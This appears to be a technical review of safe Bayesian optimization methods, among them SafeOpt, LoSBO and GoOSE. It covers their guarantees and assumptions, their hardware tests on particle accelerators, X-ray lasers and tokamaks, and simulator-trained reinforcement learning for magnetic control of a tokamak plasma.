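SafeOpt, the best-known method of safe Bayesian optimization, offers such a limit. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for problems such as electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where the wrong settings can hurt a patient. The algorithm looks for the settings with the best result, but every trial must score at least a threshold h.

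It starts with a few settings that people already know to be safe, called the seed set. After each trial, a Gaussian process predicts the result of every setting. SafeOpt turns each prediction into a range with a lower and an upper bound:

predicted result ± √β × standard deviation

The number β controls how cautious the algorithm is. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so a setting's range never widens.

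To certify settings it hasn't tried, the algorithm also needs a maximum slope L, the most that the result can change per unit of distance between settings. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h

To judge a new setting, SafeOpt starts from the worst plausible result at a safe setting and assumes that results worsen as fast as possible between the two. If the result at the new setting would still be acceptable, the setting is safe to try.

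For a quantity that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature of a wall, the rule works the other way around. Suppose the limit is 600 degrees. At setting 2.0 the wall reaches 500 degrees, plus or minus 20, and the engineers assume that the temperature changes by at most 100 degrees per unit of the setting. In the worst case the wall is at 520 degrees, which leaves a margin of 80. An increase of 0.8 units could use up this margin, so the rule certifies settings up to 2.8.

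If the true slope is 200, however, setting 2.8 heats the wall to about 660 degrees. The algorithm has applied its rule correctly and still overheated the wall. If the engineers had assumed a slope of 200, the algorithm would have stopped at 2.4, where the wall reaches 580 degrees. But with this more cautious assumption, the search moves in smaller steps and needs more shots.

The algorithm might not stop even if a reading suggests danger. Suppose it tries 2.4 before 2.8 and measures 580 degrees, again plus or minus 20. This suggests a slope of 200, although a slope of 100 is still just possible if the reading at 2.0 was 20 degrees too low and the one at 2.4 was 20 degrees too high. The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, so 2.8 remains certified because of the reading at 2.0. An operator who saw both readings would probably refuse to try 2.8.

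### Choosing the next trial, and when to stop

SafeOpt chooses each trial from two kinds of settings in the safe set. Potential maximizers are settings that might be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. Expanders are settings that might enlarge the safe set, because a result as high as their upper bound would allow the slope rule to certify at least one new setting. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest range from either group.

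Suppose the safety threshold is 1 and the safe set contains three settings. The result at A is between 9 and 11, at B between 6 and 10, and at C between 2 and 8. A and B are potential maximizers, since either could score 9 or more. C can't be the best, but if testing it could show that settings outside the safe set are also safe, SafeOpt tries C next because its range is the widest. Otherwise, SafeOpt tries B, which has the next widest range.

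A search that never tries mediocre settings like C can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 randomly generated functions, each with many different starting points, the simpler method did worse on average. It sometimes skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set and so never reached the better region beyond them.

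SafeOpt can also repeat a setting to measure it more precisely. In the wall example, if the errors are independent, four shots at 2.0 would halve the uncertainty to 10 degrees and extend the safe set from 2.8 to 2.9. The search can stop once the widest range among the potential maximizers and expanders is at most a chosen accuracy ε. SafeOpt then recommends the setting with the highest lower bound.

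### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial meets the threshold and, after enough trials, the recommended setting is within ε of the best one the algorithm could safely reach. The user chooses δ and ε. The probability applies to the entire search, so a δ of 1% means a 1% risk for all 60 shots together. If each shot had its own 1% risk, the combined risk would be 45%.

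The guarantee covers only settings that SafeOpt could safely reach. If a band of unsafe settings separates the starting point from a much better region, SafeOpt will never cross that band. The number of trials in the theorem grows with the number of reachable settings, and at least quadruples each time ε is halved.

To guarantee safety for the whole search, the ranges have to be very wide. The theorem uses

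β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of the trial, B measures how irregular the unknown function can be, and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about it. Even if γ were only 1, a δ of 5% would make the range at the tenth trial more than 200 standard deviations wide on each side. A search that cautious would hardly leave its starting point.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that most users therefore choose a fixed range of two or three standard deviations. This makes the search practical but gives up the guarantee for the whole series of trials. If the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, a setting that only just qualifies at two standard deviations has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Sixty independent trials of such settings would have a 75% chance of at least one violation. At three standard deviations,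 the chance would be 8%. Actual searches also try settings well inside the safe set, so their risk should be lower.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem requires the user to know how smooth the function is, as described by the slope L and a bound B on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A Gaussian process's kernel is a formula for how similar the results of two settings should be, given the distance between them. The kernel defines a family of functions and a norm that measures how complicated each one is. A function with sharp bends usually has a large norm. If the true function's norm is larger than B, the ranges may be too narrow to contain the true result.

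The measurement noise must also have a known limit and average to zero. A sensor that always reads 30 degrees too low violates the zero-average assumption, and repeating the shot would reduce the algorithm's estimated uncertainty around the wrong temperature.

SafeOpt's seed settings must be safe. On C-2U, the reference shots that the team repeated each morning would have been natural candidates. Safe seeds are harder to find on tokamaks, because even JET's most reliable settings disrupted about once in 30 shots. SafeOpt treats a setting as either safe or unsafe, with some noise in the measurement, so settings that disrupt only occasionally don't fit its model well.

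Finally, the machine must not change during the search, because settings judged safe from earlier measurements could become unsafe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) deals with this by including time in the model, so that older measurements count for less. This requires an estimate of how fast the machine can change.

The guarantee also covers only the quantities that the algorithm measures and has a limit for. A search that stays within the wall's temperature limit can still overload a coil if nobody included the coil's load in the constraints.

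No method, including SafeOpt, can certify an untried setting as safe without assumptions like these. However many settings an algorithm has measured, there is always a function that fits all the measurements and rises to a dangerous peak at the next setting. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how quickly results can change, or some other knowledge of the machine. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without any assumptions, since there would be no basis for choosing even the first setting. An expert who approves a setting because it is close to earlier successful shots also assumes that the machine behaves smoothly, but doesn't put a number on it.

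### Several limits at once

The original SafeOpt uses a single function as both the objective and the constraint. This makes sense if a bad result is itself the danger, as with a painful treatment, but the best result is often close to the danger. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose shortest path passes near an obstacle.

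Their version, SafeOpt-MC, measures the objective and each constraint separately in every trial. The algorithm certifies a setting only if it passes the test for every constraint. If the wall's temperature limit allows settings up to 2.8 but the coil's current limit allows settings only up to 2.5, the safe set ends at 2.5. For its next trial, the algorithm again considers potential maximizers and expanders and picks the one with the greatest uncertainty in any of the measured quantities. Since degrees and amperes aren't comparable, users may first have to put the quantities on a common scale.

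Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that all the constraints hold in all the trials with probability at least 1 − δ. For this they use narrower ranges than Sui and colleagues did:

√β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))

Here σ describes the size of the measurement noise. If σ is 0.1, γ is 10 and δ is 5%, each range extends about (B + 1.5) standard deviations on either side. That is 2.5 if B is 1 but 11.5 if B is 10, so both the safety of the search and its progress depend mostly on B, which the user has to guess.

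Their practical version does not need the slope L, which is hard to choose and can lead to unsafe trials if set too low. Instead, it certifies a setting when the Gaussian process's own ranges for that setting are within every limit. The safety proof still holds, but there is no longer a proof that the search will explore everything it safely could. This version can also withdraw a certificate when new measurements look bad, so a reading of 580 degrees at 2.4 might rule out 2.8. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the kernel's parameters before the search, because adjusting them as data come in can make the ranges misleading.

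SafeOpt-MC can also account for conditions that the operator doesn't control, called contexts. For a robot this might be the battery level, and for a fusion machine the quality of the vacuum. The algorithm learns how results vary with the context and can apply measurements from one context to another. It needs at least one certified setting in every context it encounters. If there is none, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask an expert.

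### Exploring only where it matters

Exploring the edge of the safe set can take many trials that do nothing to improve the settings. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduced StageOpt, which first enlarges the safe set and then searches inside it. This approach is simpler, but it can still spend trials on regions that don't help find better settings.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed GoOSE, a method that expands the set of settings considered safe only when there is a reason to. It is an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that does not account for safety. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of settings that are safe even in the worst plausible case, and an optimistic set of settings that might still turn out to be safe. The optimizer can suggest anything in the optimistic set, but the machine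 runs only settings in the pessimistic set.

Suppose the optimizer suggests 3.5 when the pessimistic set ends at 2.8. GoOSE looks within the pessimistic set for settings that could help certify 3.5 or the settings leading up to it, and tries the most uncertain of these. It skips the low end of the range, where trials would reveal little about 3.5. If GoOSE certifies 3.5, the machine runs it. If it can't certify 3.5 safely, it removes 3.5 from the optimistic set and the optimizer suggests another setting.

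In simulated grid worlds, GoOSE found a safe path to a goal with about 40% as many samples as an earlier method that explores in all directions. On maps of real Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid steep slopes, it needed 30% as many. Turchetta and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee for GoOSE as SafeOpt has, under similar assumptions. In their experiments, though, they used fixed ranges of a kind the theorem doesn't cover, and no slope limit.

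GoOSE can also handle tasks in which one step affects the next. In these tasks, it checks that the robot can both reach a place and get back from it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this approach to environments where the same action can have different outcomes.

### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent theory is meant to remove the need to guess B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that guarantees that depend on B can't ensure safety in practice, because engineers currently have no way to derive it from what they typically know about a machine.

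One solution is to do without B. LoSBO, which *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies to steering a car, certifies settings using only a maximum slope and a hard limit on the measurement noise. The wall example above works this way if the error can never exceed 20 degrees. If both numbers are right, every trial is certain to be safe. An engineer can also judge a slope in degrees per unit more easily than an abstract norm, and a simulation may help to estimate it. But if the assumed maximum slope is too low, the algorithm can still choose a dangerous setting, as the wall example shows.

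Another solution is to estimate B from the data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculate the norm of each, and set B to one of the largest. With 130 random functions, their formula gives a 95% probability that B is high enough, at a confidence level of 99%. Combined with a δ of 5%, this gives a probability of about 90% that the whole search is safe. The confidence level is needed because an unlucky draw of random functions could make B too low.

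This avoids guessing B directly, but the proof requires the norm of the machine's true function to behave like another random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. B can still be too low if the machine is more erratic than those functions. If B is too high, the search may stop before finding anything useful.

Smoothness may be the wrong assumption for a machine that works well up to some setting and then suddenly fails. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) allows for such jumps. Its method also generates functions that fit the data, but uses their highest and lowest values at each setting directly as the bounds. The user doesn't need to supply B or a slope, but does choose what kinds of functions to generate, which can include ones with sudden steps. The method can require a lot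 of computation. For 50 settings, one objective and one constraint, limiting the risk of wrong bounds to 1% with 99% confidence takes more than 23,000 functions.

That 1% applies to each round of the search, so the risk can again add up. Wrong bounds don't always lead to a dangerous trial, since the error may concern a setting that nobody tries. But over 60 rounds, the guarantee alone can't rule out a risk of up to 60% that a dangerous trial occurs.

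Other work relaxes the assumptions about noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the safety proof to several types of noise. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives bounds for noise with more frequent large errors, and even for noise with a known limit only on its variance. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, cover errors that are correlated between measurements, as can happen when a sensor drifts. They still need a bound on the function's norm, but their error bounds are as narrow as their assumptions allow, which lets a search move faster without extra risk. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives similarly tight bounds for noise with a hard limit.

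*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) instead aims to keep violations at a chosen rate. After each trial, the algorithm checks whether the result was unsafe and adjusts how cautious it is. This makes it less dependent on a correct model, but it has to violate a limit to detect that it was not cautious enough. The method could suit a search where a violation would waste a shot, but not one where it would break a coil.

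In reinforcement learning, the SOOPER method starts from an existing safe controller and falls back on it when necessary. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that SOOPER's performance approaches the best possible and that its total losses during learning grow more and more slowly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes at least one safe controller, along with a model whose uncertainty range includes the machine's true behavior. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that any method needs at least a certain number of measurements to learn how a machine behaves.

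## Do the safety guarantees hold on real machines?

SafeOpt's safety proof doesn't cover the usual shortcut of using a fixed range of a few standard deviations. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) looked for a version of SafeOpt that used the theorem's formula instead and found none.

They describe two further problems. Anyone who does use the formula has to guess B, the bound on the function's irregularity. SafeOpt also has to check every combination of settings on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three settings. With ten values per setting, three settings make 1,000 combinations and 16 settings make ten million billion.

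### How often the shortcut fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on artificial functions, where they could calculate exactly which settings were safe. They generated 100 functions of a single setting and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. Each run had 20 trials, with new measurement noise every time. The true value of B was 10.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
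|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

A run is unsafe if at least one trial goes beyond the safety limit. Performance is measured on a scale from 0% at that limit to 100% at the best possible result.

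Fiedler and colleagues emphasize the result for the worst of the 100 functions, where the shortcut led to 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The average across the functions was about a seventh of that. Still, an engineer with one machine can't know whether it behaves like the average function or the worst one.

The team set δ to 1%, so the theorem limits unsafe runs to at most 1% for each function separately. In the row with B = 2.5, 13.4% of the runs on the worst function were unsafe, even though the average across functions was only 0.9%.

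With the correct B, no runs were unsafe, but almost a third never got started. Doubling B as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds. An engineer whose search doesn't start will be tempted to lower B until it does, and nothing in the algorithm shows when B is too low.

A wrong kernel can also cause safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a kernel in which results stay similar over four times the true distance, and some runs became unsafe. The share of unsafe runs is unclear because they report 12.57% across all cases but only 9.43% (943 out of 10,000) for the worst function, and an average can't be higher than the worst case.

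### Two repairs and what they still assume

The first repair, Real-β-SafeOpt, is the original algorithm with a newer formula that a computer can evaluate during the search. Each range extends this many standard deviations on either side of the prediction:

B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(D/δ))

R describes the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. D is a determinant calculated from the settings tried so far, and it grows quickly when the trials are far apart and slowly when they repeat the same setting. If R is 0.1, λ is 0.01 and δ is 1%, then after one trial with a standard kernel, D is 101 and the range extends B + 4.3 standard deviations. With a B of 10, that is more than 14 standard deviations, compared with two for the shortcut, which explains why so many runs never got started.

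Real-β-SafeOpt solves only the first problem. Its user still has to supply B and meet SafeOpt's other assumptions.

The second repair is LoSBO, which works without B. It certifies a new setting if

measured result − noise limit − slope × distance ≥ threshold

This test doesn't use the Gaussian process, which only guides the choice among the certified settings. Engineers can therefore change its kernel or the width of its ranges during a search without making any trial less safe, but they give up the proof that the search will eventually find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could get stuck on some functions, though they never saw this happen.

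They also suggest doubling the noise limit in the formula. Otherwise, LoSBO may try a setting that is only just safe, and noise can then push the reading past the threshold. Such a trial does no harm, but an operator who sees the reading may order an emergency stop.

LoSBO's zero in the table depends on a generous test, in which the team calculated each function's steepest slope and gave LoSBO that number plus 10%. On a real machine, nobody can measure the steepest slope beforehand, because the measurements would themselves be trials that have to be safe. The test shows that LoSBO works when the slope is right, but the team didn't try one that was too low.

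For searches with more settings, Fiedler and colleagues propose LoS-GP-UCB, a variant that needs no grid. The program treats a ball of settings around each past trial as certified safe, with a radius equal to the trial's remaining margin divided by the slope. It then looks for the most promising setting inside each ball.

The same group's 2025 paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, recommends LoSBO to control engineers, who often tune a controller while it runs the actual plant. These engineers can't find a good range width by trial and error, because the errors would happen on the plant. The paper contains no new experiments. The group's later paper, *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extends LoSBO to several constraints at once.

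Despite newer methods such as those of Tokmak and colleagues, the September 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* still warns that safety depends heavily on the parameters of the Gaussian process. It cites reports of safety violations after developers chose these parameters badly.

### Drones

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran some of the earliest hardware tests, using SafeOpt to tune the flight controllers of quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. They reported success, but Fiedler and colleagues list their program among those that set the confidence bounds at two standard deviations instead of the width the theorem requires. The flights are therefore evidence that this shortcut can work, but they didn't test the theorem.

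Mistakes with a small drone also tend to do little harm. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a robot can sometimes crash without damage, so that only one trial is lost. In that case they recommend a method that accepts a few crashes, because it can try riskier settings and find better ones.

### A proton beam of more than a megawatt

Mistakes can do much more harm at the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA), at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Its beam carries 1.3 megawatts, and stray protons can damage the machine and make it radioactive. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) tested several algorithms that adjusted HIPA's quadrupoles, the magnets that focus the beam, to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 beam-loss signals.

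The constraints came from 224 signals that can trigger an interlock. Most were readings from beam-loss monitors or measurements of current and temperature in the blocks that trim the beam. If a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, the team used the warning level as the limit.

Their method, LineBO, avoids SafeOpt's grid by searching along one line at a time. It first tries settings close to the best one so far, two for each magnet, to find a promising direction. It then runs ten trials along a line in that direction, so a full round with 16 magnets takes 42 trials. In the main version, A-LineBO-loc, each trial along the line can be at most 10% of the allowed range away from the current best setting.

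The team began at about a twentieth of the normal beam current, with five magnets deliberately set badly. The safe versions caused no interlocks. Unconstrained LineBO caused one at step 19, and Nelder-Mead, a classical search method that also ignores constraints, caused one at step 12. CMA-ES, an unconstrained evolutionary method, crossed a limit at step 12 but didn't trigger an interlock. CMA-ES reduced the losses to about the same level as the safe versions.

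At full current, the algorithms tuned all 16 quadrupoles in that part of the machine, starting from the normal settings. A-LineBO-loc completed two runs without an interlock. C-LineBO-loc, which has the same safety test but adjusts one magnet at a time, caused an interlock after 110 steps, and CMA-ES caused one after 50. So one of the three full-current runs with this safety test ended in an interlock.

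Kirschner and colleagues offer two explanations. To save computing time, they had merged the 224 constraints into a single one that followed whichever signal was closest to its limit. When a different signal becomes the closest, the merged curve bends sharply, and a Gaussian process fits sharp bends badly. They had also left no safety margin, so noise in a signal near its limit could have pushed it over.

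The researchers now recommend a 10% margin, which they had used in the low-current experiment, where the program modeled all 224 constraints separately. The abstract's "up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints" is accurate, but the 16-magnet runs merged the constraints into one and used no margin. The recommended configuration has run without violations only with five magnets and a weak beam.

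Kirschner and colleagues also used narrower ranges, of one standard deviation, than any of the programs that Fiedler and colleagues criticize for using two to four. With a range this narrow and no added safety margin, a setting that only just qualifies as safe has a 16% chance of being unsafe, even if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Kirschner and colleagues caution that no method can guarantee safety if the system behaves in a way the algorithm did not anticipate.

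When the algorithm was wrong, the interlock protected the machine. But it stopped the beam before the computer recorded the measurement, so nobody knows how far the signal went over its limit. Without that measurement, the algorithm also learned less from its worst mistake than from an ordinary trial.

The gain at full current was modest because the machine was already close to its best settings. Kirschner and colleagues report that A-LineBO-loc matched or beat both CMA-ES and the loss level operators achieve by hand. The step limit also saved time. In the low-current experiment, a version without it took about 1.5 times as long because the machine's feedback systems needed longer to settle after big changes.

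Staff did much of the safety work. System experts helped choose the range for each magnet, typically 2 amperes in either direction, as operators do. The program drew live plots of the settings it classified as safe, and an expert could make it more cautious if the plots looked too optimistic. *Automation of accelerator tuning with safety constraints using Bayesian Optimisation* (Snuverink, 2022) shows an interface that lets staff pause the search or return the machine to any earlier step. The slides also state that an "Operator is still needed". However, each step takes about five seconds, so the operator can watch the search but can hardly compare 16 magnet settings with 224 signals before each trial.

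### Two X-ray lasers

The same institute runs SwissFEL, which fires electrons through long rows of magnets called undulators to produce X-ray pulses. Stray electrons gradually demagnetize the undulators. The goal of the tuning is to make the pulses as strong as possible.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes tests with 5 to 40 settings selected by machine experts. The safe version of LineBO satisfied the constraints on loss monitor readings and minimum pulse energy. According to Snuverink, requiring a minimum energy raised the average pulse energy during the search and led to a better final result. One possible reason is that the search ran fewer trials at poor settings.

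In a later test, Kirschner and colleagues merged 16 loss monitors into one constraint and adjusted the beam's target position at 10 places, or 24 according to the caption of their results. All three algorithms in the comparison reached a similar pulse energy. No losses were observed even with CMA-ES, which has no constraints, so the test provides little evidence about whether the constraints work. The step limit did keep the pulses steadier, which matters when other scientists are using the X-rays at the same time.

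The hardware test of safe Bayesian optimization for the European XFEL, near Hamburg, took place on a smaller system, although the XFEL itself often appears in lists of machines tuned this way. Lasers distribute a timing signal along the 3.4-kilometer facility, and a controller with two adjustable gains stabilizes each laser or link. In *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System*, Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2023) simulated a chain of five such parts, with ten gains in total. The timing error was both the objective and the safety signal, and it had to stay below a threshold.

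The algorithm does the dangerous part of the search first, enlarging the safe set with cautious, fixed model parameters. It then freezes the set before fitting the parameters to the data, so a bad fit can slow the search but can't add anything to the safe set. In the simulation, it found the best gains after 296 trials, compared with 671 for SafeOpt.

Lübsen and colleagues ran their tests on a laboratory system with one laser and one link at the research center DESY. They repeated each search from ten starting points and found good gains in about 80 seconds, five times faster than Nelder-Mead. They report speed and timing error for these tests but don't count violations. They acknowledge that their safety proof requires information that is usually unavailable, such as the maximum slope.

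### What accelerator groups do now

Several recent accelerator projects keep the search near settings that already work, move in small steps and rely on the machine's interlocks to catch mistakes, rather than learning a safe set.

SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, has to keep injecting particles into its two 3-kilometer rings. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes a tool that the laboratory used during normal operation in November and December 2024. Its safety goal was to avoid beam aborts, in which the machine's protection system dumps the beam. The tool adjusted only three settings, which Kato and Mitsuka chose partly because changing them was unlikely to damage equipment.

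The tool first searched a small region around the current settings. After 40 trials, it recentered the region on the best point found and searched again. The region's size was based on operators' experience that nothing suddenly goes wrong so close to working settings. Between trials, the tool adjusted the magnets gradually. In one test, the beam's vertical position could vary by 0.02 millimeters, and crossing that range took 14 small steps.

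The share of particles that the ring captured rose by up to 32%. Kato and Mitsuka estimate that changes of up to 7.9% in one ring and 10% in the other could be ordinary fluctuation, so the best results were well above what fluctuation would explain. They also note that the best settings drift within hours and that old settings often work poorly when reused. SafeOpt assumes that the machine stays the same, so it is poorly suited to these conditions.

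The Los Alamos Neutron Science Center has a similar problem with drift. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, November 2026) describes a search over the strength and timing of the electric fields in four accelerating tanks, eight settings in all. In the simulations, each trial could change a field's strength by at most 0.2 percent and its timing by at most 0.2 degrees, so moving from the middle of the search range to the edge took at least 15 trials.

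Leon and colleagues used Bayesian optimization on the real machine to get close to good settings quickly, then switched to extremum seeking, which makes small adjustments and follows the drift. Beam losses at the end of the accelerator fell by about 25%. They mention that they could have added an explicit limit on losses, but in their simulations the step limit was enough to keep most of the beam intact.

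A step limit is a weaker safeguard than a safe set because a search can still cross a safety limit in small steps. But it does restrict how far the first bad trial goes past that limit. Suppose the wall in the earlier example heats up by at most 100 degrees per unit of the setting, and each step is at most 0.2 units. If the last trial was within the temperature limit, the next can exceed it by no more than 20 degrees. An interlock or an operator can then stop the search before it goes further. If the true slope is twice as steep, the excess is at most 40 degrees, so a wrong estimate of the slope does limited harm. This works well for machines that can survive a small violation, but not for a tokamak in which slightly crossing a limit can cause a full disruption.

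Some hazards are unrelated to the beam. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) describes a program that steers ion beams while continuously monitoring an interlock for loss of vacuum. The steering devices briefly stop responding whenever their polarity switches, so the program waits five seconds each time. A Gaussian process trained on beam current would be unlikely to discover this pause, but people who know the equipment can add the wait as a fixed rule.

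### Between shots on a tokamak

Researchers have also used Bayesian optimization to choose settings between shots on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) used it to try to prevent tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect into islands that leak heat. A disruption can follow. Microwave beams aimed at the right place can prevent these instabilities, but researchers often struggle to find that place.

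The algorithm described the microwave heating with three numbers: its center, width and strength. A neural network trained on past DIII-D shots predicted how long the plasma would last before tearing. A Gaussian process then corrected the prediction, using 125 similar past shots and the result of each new one. The few minutes between shots are long enough to update the Gaussian process but too short to retrain the network.

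The team had two hours on the machine. They first repeated an old shot that had developed a tearing instability, to confirm that the instability still occurred. They then ran eight shots with heating the algorithm had chosen, and four stayed stable.

Sonker and colleagues call this a 117% improvement. Their baseline is 61 earlier DIII-D shots with similar settings, in which people chose the heating. The plasma tore in 47 of them and stayed stable in 14, a success rate of 23%. The rise from 23% to 50% is 27 percentage points, or 117% of the original rate.

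The team says that eight shots are too few for statistical significance. If the true success rate were still 23%, there would be about a 9% chance of getting four or more stable shots out of eight. The old shots also spanned several years, on a machine that had changed in the meantime, and nobody alternated the algorithm's choices with an expert's on the same day. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm.

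The search had no safety constraint. It maximized the predicted time before tearing, with a bonus for uncertain settings. A plasma that takes longer to tear is also safer, so this objective gave some of the protection a constraint would. But the bonus favored heating profiles with unknown effects, and half of the shots tore. Protection against a harmful shot must have come from DIII-D's own limits and control system, and from the people running the session. They set the target pressure for each shot, converted the algorithm's choice into angles for the microwave beams and entered the angles into the control system.

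The experiment also revealed a problem for any method that certifies settings in advance. Microwave sources sometimes failed or were unavailable, so the plasma received considerably different heating from what the algorithm had requested. Sonker and colleagues gave the Gaussian process the measured heating after each shot, which kept the model accurate. But a safety certificate for the requested setting would not have covered the setting that was used. A safe search would need a margin for errors in the settings as well as in the results.

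### What a run without violations can show

Hardware tests are short, so a record with no violations is weaker evidence than it seems. If trials are independent and each has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on p, which is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a violation | Violation rate could still be as high as |
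|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 8 or 20 trials the exact solution is somewhat lower than 3/n, so the table gives that.)

A laboratory would have to run about 3,500 shots without damage to show by testing alone that the risk per shot is below about 0.09%, the level that keeps the risk for a 60-shot day at 5%. That would take almost two months at C-2U's best rate.

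Even these numbers are optimistic for a step-by-step search, because its trials aren't independent. Each one is close to the last, so a hundred steps in a safe region may be little evidence that the next region is safe. At HIPA, C-LineBO-loc took 110 steps before it caused an interlock, so a 100-step test would have recorded none.

It may be fairer to count whole runs. A-LineBO-loc completed two at full current without an interlock, which is compatible with an interlock rate of up to 78% per run. Simulations by Fiedler and colleagues show that having so few runs is a practical concern. On their worst function, the two-standard-deviation shortcut led to a violation in 29% of runs, yet a developer who tried it three times would have had a 36% chance of seeing no violations.

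The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Clean runs with a weak beam don't count toward n for a strong one, nor do runs from before a repair or with a different set of magnets. A violation also counts only if a sensor measured it. An undulator, for example, could slowly demagnetize over a long series of trials that all stayed within their limits.

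## Can a plasma controller learn without exploring on the machine?

A controller that needs 100,000 trials can run them in a simulation, where a disruption ends the run but damages no hardware. Developers either program the simulation from the equations of plasma physics or train neural networks on past shots to predict how the plasma will respond.

### Training in a physics simulator

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a physics simulator to train controllers for TCV. TCV is a Swiss research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 meters high and 19 control coils that can form the plasma into many different shapes. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and have to redo much of this work for each new shape.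 The team replaced these controllers with a single neural network that reads the magnetic sensors 10,000 times a second and sets the voltage on the coils.

The simulator calculates the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and the shape in which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure. It uses two adjustable numbers to describe the pressure and how strongly the current concentrates in the middle, rather than calculating how heat moves through the plasma. Nobody knows the exact values of these numbers during a shot, so the team drew new ones for each simulated run from ranges seen in past experiments, and varied the plasma's electrical resistance in the same way. The controller never received these values, so it had to find commands that worked for all of them. The team also added the delays, sensor noise and power supply errors it had identified on TCV.

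Training took one to three days on 5,000 copies of the simulator. During training, random variation was added to the network's commands to find better ones. The team removed this variation before running the network on TCV, so the controller did no deliberate exploration on the machine.

During training, the reward scored each objective, such as how closely the plasma's edge followed the target shape, from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into one number. If a simulated run crossed a safe operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, the run stopped and the controller received a large negative reward. The program also stopped runs that reached conditions where the team knew the simulator was inaccurate, because the controller might otherwise have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

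The team also used the reward to train the controller to handle a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies sometimes get stuck at zero when a coil's current changes direction. When the team penalized currents near zero, the controller learned to apply more voltage as the current crossed zero.

Training of this kind makes the controller less likely to violate a limit in conditions that resemble the simulation. But nothing in the network prevents it from issuing a command that would cross a limit during a real shot, so the machine still needs clamps and interlocks.

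On TCV, a conventional controller formed each plasma and handed it to the learned controller after about 0.09 seconds. In the first test, the learned controller's typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimeters in the shape. The team had aimed for 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters. It did not retune the network on the machine. Another learned controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

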